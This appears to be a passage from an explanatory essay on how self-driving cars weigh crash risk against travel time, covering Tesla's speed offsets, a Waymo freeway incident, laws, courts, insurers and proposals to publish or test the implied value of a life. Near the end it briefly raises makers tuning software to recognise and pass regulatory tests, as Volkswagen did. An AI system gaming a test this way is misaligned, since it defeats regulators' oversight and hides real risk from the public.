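At the parked vans, a car that follows only the price is very careful when it has one passenger and nobody behind it. At the figure of 700,000 hours per life used earlier for this street, it slows from 20 mph to 10 if that cuts the chance of killing a child by more than 1 in 225 million, so a cap of 1 in 10 million would rarely matter. But if 200 cars are queuing behind and each also loses 11 seconds, slowing is worthwhile at that figure only if it cuts the chance by at least about 1 in 1.1 million. If passing at 20 mph carries a 1 in 2 million chance of killing a child, the car could keep its speed under the price alone, but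 the cap would make it slow down however long the queue was.

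## Who sets the price

Somebody has to choose a price and a cap before the car at the parked vans can follow them. Passengers, manufacturers, governments, courts and insurers all influence that choice today, mostly without stating a number.

### Passengers

Tesla comes closest to letting the person in the car choose. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake and accelerate on city streets and motorways. A human driver must still watch the road and remains legally responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), American drivers can pick from modes called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, and the system can exceed the speed limit.

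In Europe, Tesla offered a more direct control called Speed Offset, which let drivers choose how far above the speed limit the car could go, at first by up to 50%. Choosing an offset amounts to choosing a VSL. If the speed limit is the best speed at some VSL, a driver who goes faster is choosing as if the VSL were lower, and the earlier formula with *k* = 4 gives how much lower.

| Speed above the limit | Travel time saved | Rise in deaths per km | Implied cut in the VSL |
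|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 46% | 38% |
| 20% | 17% | 107% | 60% |
| 50% | 33% | 406% | 87% |

The driver sees only the first column.

The argument for letting passengers choose is that they value time differently. The most impatient quarter of Prague's taxi passengers valued an hour about 3.5 times as highly as the most patient quarter, and someone on the way to a hospital may value it even more. But a faster setting endangers people outside the car, who get none of the time saved. Van Benthem found a similar gap between drivers' interests and society's on American highways.

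A driver may also get a speed that nobody chose. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) over three days and about 400 km (Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*, 2026). FSD drove at an average of 44 km/h in 55% of the 30 km/h zones and displayed the wrong limit in 90% of them, according to Landymore's *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (2026). The screen often showed 50 km/h just after the system had recognised a 30 km/h sign.

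Driving at 44 instead of 30 km/h saves 38 seconds per kilometre. If the car hits a pedestrian without braking, the higher speed raises their chance of dying from about 5% to about 17%, according to Hussain and colleagues' curve. The test was small, and the group that ran it had a cause to promote, though it also praised FSD for its caution around pedestrians and for often giving way to them. The speeding seems to have come mainly from a mistake about the speed limit, which a better weighing of risk against travel time would not have fixed.

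European regulators disagreed over how to respond to the speeding functions. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026, and other countries then recognised its approval. Danish and Estonian officials stressed that the driver is responsible for the car's speed. The Swedish Transport Administration wanted Tesla to remove the ability to exceed the limit, and Germany offered its support if Tesla renamed the system and capped the offset at 10%, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

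Tesla then requested changes along those lines, and RDW approved them on 3 November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, and the offset returns to zero whenever the car starts. Twelve EU countries have accepted the Dutch approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. All the member states may vote on 15 December on extending it across the EU, which would need the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the population. If the proposal fails, the existing approvals lapse after six months.

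The 10% cap looks more like a compromise between governments than the result of an appraisal. It still lets a driver accept 46% more deaths per kilometre to save 9% of the travel time. Making the driver responsible determines who pays the fine, but it does little to protect pedestrians, and it can't work in a robotaxi, where nobody on board is driving.

### Settings for other people's risk

In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let owners set a car to favour its passengers, favour other people or treat everyone equally. They meant it for crashes in which the car can't avoid harming someone, but it could also set how the car weighs ordinary risks. Human drivers already make such choices and answer for them, and a knob would leave those choices with the owner rather than the manufacturer.

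The obvious objection to letting buyers choose the setting is that they would be deciding how much to risk other people's lives to save time. The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that everyone can also end up worse off if each owner picks the setting that suits them, so one setting should be compulsory for everyone.

This could happen with the car on the open road. If half of the people it kills are outside it, an owner who ignores them chooses 101 km/h instead of 88. When every owner does so, each saves time worth 3.2 cents per kilometre, but the cost of deaths rises by 4.6 cents. People who are outside cars as often as inside them lose 1.4 cents per kilometre by their own valuations, and people who rarely travel by car lose much more. An owner cannot avoid this loss by slowing down alone, because other people's cars still endanger them.

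This argument applies only to settings that raise the risk to people outside the vehicle. Passengers could still choose a slower or gentler ride than the default, which would delay the drivers behind them by a few seconds but put nobody in much more danger.

### Makers

In a driverless taxi, the company chooses how to trade crash risk against travel time. Waymo says it designed its software to avoid speeding. In 2014, when Waymo was still a Google project, its lead software engineer, Dmitri Dolgov, said the cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when surrounding traffic did, because going slower could be more dangerous.

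A company whose cars keep to the limit still has many choices to make, such as how small a gap they merge into and how long they wait for someone who might cross. In late 2025 a senior product manager at Waymo told The Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that it needed this to expand on San Francisco's busy streets. Assertive driving can be safe, since a car that hesitates at every junction confuses other drivers and encourages them to cut in. Waymo publishes detailed crash records, which would eventually show whether the change had made its cars more dangerous, but it doesn't publish how much risk its software allows to save a minute.

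On 6 November 2026, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco while a crew cleared debris. A driverless Waymo looked for a way round and edged towards an opening before officers closed it, according to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by restricting Waymo's freeway driving, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety, and that the company paused freeway rides everywhere.

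Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo later recalled its software over its handling of closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic. The recall suggests that the software had trouble interpreting the officers' actions. Such errors are more dangerous when a planner puts heavy weight on progress, but nobody outside the company can tell how much that weight contributed in this case.

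Robotaxi companies have a commercial reason to drive faster, because a car that finishes one ride sooner can start another. Suppose that each extra hour of a car's time earns the operator $30 after running costs, and that fares also reflect the passenger's $21.80 an hour. An operator that paid the full social cost of deaths would then choose 105 km/h on the open road instead of 88, and deaths per kilometre would double. (Part of the $30 is a real saving to society, because faster cars mean that a city needs fewer of them.)

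Fear of a scandal, by contrast, makes companies more cautious. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about what happened. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. If a company sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that a death will lose it a $10 billion business, it has a reason to add $10 million to the price it puts on each death. That would make it more cautious than the official American value requires, but mostly about crashes likely to draw bad publicity.

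In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, by Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, the traffic regulator tries to minimise the total cost of precautions and crashes, while the maker tries to minimise the expected cost of production and crashes. These aims coincide only if the maker pays for all the harm its cars do and gets the full value of the time they save.

Carmakers have the best information about how their cars behave, and they can correct a whole fleet with one update. That is a strong reason to let them estimate the risks, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much risk a stranger should bear.

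### Speed limits as a public price

Legislators can argue that the public has already set a price through speed limits, which have democratic backing, apply to everyone and are easy to check. But limits were set for human drivers. Under the earlier assumptions, if an automated car is as dangerous as a human-driven one, going slightly faster than 65 mph saves about 270,000 hours of travel per extra death. That is less than half of the 628,000 hours implied by the official American values, so a 65 mph limit is too high. If the car is ten times as safe, the saving rises to 2.7 million hours per death, and the limit is too low.

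There is a separate dispute over whether an automated car may break the speed limit to keep up with traffic. In *Article 39*, its case for European approval, Tesla asks for permission to drive at a speed that suits the surrounding traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". To support the request, Tesla examined 708 randomly chosen European samples in which FSD had exceeded the detected limit. The car was at or below the median speed of surrounding traffic in 98% of the high-speed cases, and almost never went faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

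These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The sample includes only drives above the speed limit the car detected, so it would have excluded a case like the Belgian test, where the car drove at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone while displaying a limit of 50. Matching the median also doesn't show that the median is safe for pedestrians.

Matching faster traffic may improve safety, since crashes are more common where speeds vary more, but this applies mainly to busy, fast roads. On a street with parked vans and nobody behind, the car has no traffic to match. The Swedish Transport Administration said that letting automated systems exceed limits systematically "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, calls on governments to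 reject both of Tesla's speed functions.

The case for matching traffic also weakens as automated cars become common. If most cars on a road are automated and match the cars around them, their speed depends on how fast the remaining human drivers go. If the automated cars keep to the limit instead, they slow everyone down, and speeds vary less without anyone speeding.

A narrower permission might keep most of the benefit. According to Finland's transport agency, Traficom, Tesla's contextual speed setting adapts to other traffic when the detected speed limit is uncertain or inaccurate. A rule could allow that and still forbid speeding when the limit is clear.

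### What the law requires now

The main rules for automated driving differ in how much of the trade-off they settle.

| Rules | Main requirement | What this does |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | As safe as careful and competent human drivers, or safer | Sets a human benchmark |
| UN Regulation 157, for automated driving on motorways | Minimum following distances, and no crashes that the system could foresee and prevent | Fixes part of the trade-off and uses a human benchmark for the rest |
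| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, 2022 | A suggested limit of one death per 10 million hours | Comes close to fixing a trade-off |
| US federal rules | No performance standard for automated driving yet | Leaves it to the maker |
| California | Traffic law and permit conditions | Leaves it to the maker, within speed limits |
| China | Permits for particular cars, roads and speeds | Caps speed and leaves the rest largely to the maker |

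The British Act requires a self-driving car to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Ministers must explain what is acceptable in a statement of safety principles. The statement could specify how much extra crash risk is acceptable for a given saving in travel time, but the Act doesn't require this. A human benchmark, like a positive risk balance, would allow very safe software to drive at a wide range of speeds. The government has planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

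The UN regulation requires an automated car travelling at 60 km/h to stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle in front. It also describes a model of a competent and careful driver with a set reaction time and braking strength. Authorities can use this model to decide which crashes a system should have prevented.

The EU's suggested limit of one death per 10 million hours is the nearest thing to an official price, since a cap on deaths per hour works like one. With *k* = 4, it equals 2.5 million hours of travel per life, about four times the American figure. Under this limit, a car as dangerous as a human-driven one could go no faster than 67 km/h on the open road, while one with software ten times as safe could go 106 km/h. Manufacturers may use a different measure, though, if they can show that the risk is reasonable compared with similar transport.

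Tesla's system falls under another UN regulation, No. 171, because it assists a human driver. RDW could approve it only through an exemption for new technology that is as safe as the existing rules require. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and a comparison with recent Teslas that lacked the system, and concludes that the system is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems. That benchmark doesn't specify how much risk the system may add to save time.

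By the time of that statement, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with the system, without what RDW calls relevant incidents. Even at the American death rate used earlier, one would expect only 0.18 deaths over that distance, so it is still too short to show whether the system makes fatal crashes more or less likely.

The procedure is also a problem. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that national officials discuss the exemption behind closed doors and outsiders have no formal way to comment. If the officials authorise the system, the European Commission must then propose changes to the general rules. A vote on one company's product could therefore decide how fast other makers' systems may drive.

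In the United States, the federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate a car and seek a recall if a defect makes it unreasonably dangerous. It used this power to investigate whether the taxi in Santa Monica had shown appropriate caution. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, reports that in July 2026 the agency said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. California controls permits, and since July 2026 its police have been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Neither government tells companies how to trade crash risk against travel time when choosing among legal speeds.

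China sets maximum speeds for automated driving in individual permits. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved two models that can drive themselves in limited conditions, one at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing. Several cities, including Beijing and Shenzhen, also have their own rules for automated vehicles.

### The negligence test

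If legislators don't settle the trade-off, a court may have to judge it after a crash. The court may use the Hand Rule, a test that weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected harm.

Suppose that slowing from 20 mph to 10 for the parked vans cuts the chance of killing a child from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 20 million. At $14 million per death, the expected harm prevented is

(1/2,000,000 − 1/20,000,000) × $14 million = $6.30.

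Slowing down delays one passenger by about 11 seconds, which is worth six cents. A court that counted only that delay would find the car negligent for not slowing down, because the expected harm is about a hundred times greater. But if 200 cars are queuing behind and each loses the same time, the burden rises to about $12, and a court that counted everyone's delay would excuse the car.

Liu and colleagues hoped that makers could use this calculation to show that they had met their duty of care. In practice, judges and juries rarely make it. They are more likely to ask what a reasonable driver would have done, and they can see an injured child but not the minutes saved by thousands of other passengers.

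Low awards can also encourage makers to choose higher speeds. Compensation can be far below the VSL, especially for a child with no earnings to replace. If a maker expected to pay only $3 million per death and could recover the full value of passengers' time through fares, its most profitable speed on the open road would be 119 km/h instead of 88, and deaths per kilometre would be about 3.4 times as high. Making companies pay for every crash, whether or not they were negligent, wouldn't solve this unless the payments reflected the full value of the risk.

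Courts are independent of the vehicle's maker, can demand its internal documents, and give victims a hearing, which planners and appraisals do not. But they act only after someone is hurt, and separate juries can award very different damages for the same behaviour.

### Why makers avoid writing the price down

American juries have sometimes punished car makers for calculating what a life was worth. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned when a drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu from behind and its fuel tank caught fire. The evidence included a 1973 memo by an engineer at General Motors, which multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel fires by $200,000 each and divided the result by 41 million cars:

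500 × $200,000 ÷ 41 million = about $2.40 per car.

A judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion.

The jurors might have objected to the low figure or to pricing lives at all. $200,000 in 1973 is about $1.5 million today, roughly a tenth of the official American value of a life.

Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) helps to separate these explanations. Nearly 500 jury-eligible adults read about a car maker whose design had led to deaths, then decided whether to punish it and by how much. They tended to punish the company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safer design against the value of the lives it would save than if it had done no such analysis. When the company used a higher value of life, which should have made it spend more on safety, participants chose larger awards instead of smaller ones. Viscusi's explanation is that people took the figure as a starting point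 and thought a punishment had to exceed it to teach the company a lesson.

The study is more than 25 years old, and its participants read short written cases without deliberating as a jury would. Judges can also reduce an award, as the one in Los Angeles did. But a company's lawyers have to plan for what a jury might do, and the finding gives them little reason to recommend an explicit price, however high.

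Suppose two makers sell identical cars and each expects ten lawsuits over deaths. One of them has a document stating the price it puts on a life. If that document adds a one in five chance of $50 million in punitive damages to each case, it raises the company's expected costs by $100 million without changing how its cars drive.

Neither of the usual ways of building driving software produces such a document. Engineers who adjust weights by hand until the car drives acceptably never have to convert them into dollars per life. Software that imitates human drivers doesn't need hand-set weights at all. Tesla describes FSD as a neural network that learns from good human driving, a design with no line of code where a lawyer could find the price. Both methods have engineering advantages, and there is no evidence that any company chose either for legal reasons. But the law gives makers no incentive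 to use an objective that outsiders can check, and may well discourage them from using one.

### Insurers

Insurers put a price on crashes whenever they set a premium. In Britain, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer has to compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from the maker. In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when Full Self-Driving (FSD) was driving.

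An insurer could also charge by speed setting, which would make passengers pay for some of the danger to other people. Suppose a passenger on the open road could go 10% faster than 88 km/h. Each kilometre, this would save time worth 2.3 cents but add a risk of death valued at 2.9 cents. If half of that risk falls on people outside the car, a selfish passenger counts only 1.4 cents of it and speeds up. With an extra premium of 1.4 cents per kilometre, the faster setting would no longer be worth choosing.

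But the claims insurers pay for a death can be much lower than the VSL. If insurers paid $3 million per death, the extra premium would be only about 0.3 cents, too little to change the passenger's choice. Insurers also know little about crash rates at each setting until many people have used it. Premiums can therefore support a price that someone else has set, but relying on premiums alone would usually make the price too low.

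### Publishing or testing the price

Di and colleagues adopt a definition of accountability that requires the values behind a system's decisions to come from an open process involving everyone affected. A modest first step for automated driving would be to show people how much crash risk a vehicle's driving objective allows in order to save a given amount of travel time.

A government could require each maker to publish the hours per life that its software implies, with separate figures for people inside and outside the car. Buyers, cities and pedestrians could then compare the figures between makers and with the values the government uses for roads. Since the rate usually varies with the situation, a maker could report it for a standard set of scenes, such as a row of parked vans, a motorway and a crosswalk the car can't see.

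Published weights could still mislead. If the software underestimates the chance of a crash tenfold, a maker could honestly report 628,000 hours per life while actually accepting a death for every 63,000 hours saved. Makers would therefore also have to publish how well their predictions match real crashes and near misses. A maker whose software only imitates human drivers would have no weights to report.

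A regulator could avoid both problems by testing what the car does. Suppose the regulator sends a car past 100 metres of parked vans and uses its own estimates of the danger at each speed. The car chooses 15 mph.

| Change in speed | Time saved | Added chance of a death | Hours saved per death | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 mph | 7.5 seconds | 1 in 50 million | 104,000 | Accepts |
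| 15 to 20 mph | 3.7 seconds | 1 in 20 million | 21,000 | Refuses |

The car behaves as if a life were worth between 21,000 and 104,000 hours, far below the official American figure. The added risks in this example are invented, and a real regulator would have to estimate them from data on how often people step out from between vehicles. Those estimates would be uncertain, but they would be public and the same for every manufacturer. The test would work equally well on a planner with explicit weights and on a neural network.

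Tsipursky makes a related proposal for emergencies and other unusual situations. Regulators would test a robotaxi's behavior without reading all its code, and the public would get a plain-language "safety contract" explaining how the car behaves. The contract could also say how much the car slows down near hidden crossings or schools, which most people would find easier to judge than a figure in hours per life.

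Disclosure would face two obstacles. The first is commercial secrecy, which RDW gives as the reason it can't always release details of an approval. A figure for hours per life would reveal little about how the software works, so that objection is much weaker than it would be for code or training data. The second is that juries might punish makers who disclose the figure. A law requiring every maker to publish it would at least stop one company from looking uniquely callous. A government could also set a minimum value and bar courts from treating a maker's use of that value as evidence of recklessness. Victims could still claim compensation, and could still seek punishment if the maker had hidden a danger or misreported the figure.

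Makers could also tune their software to pass a test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A regulator would do better to calculate the exchange rate from ordinary trips, using records of where each car drove, how fast, and what its sensors could detect. RDW already requires Tesla to report monthly on how its system performs on the road.
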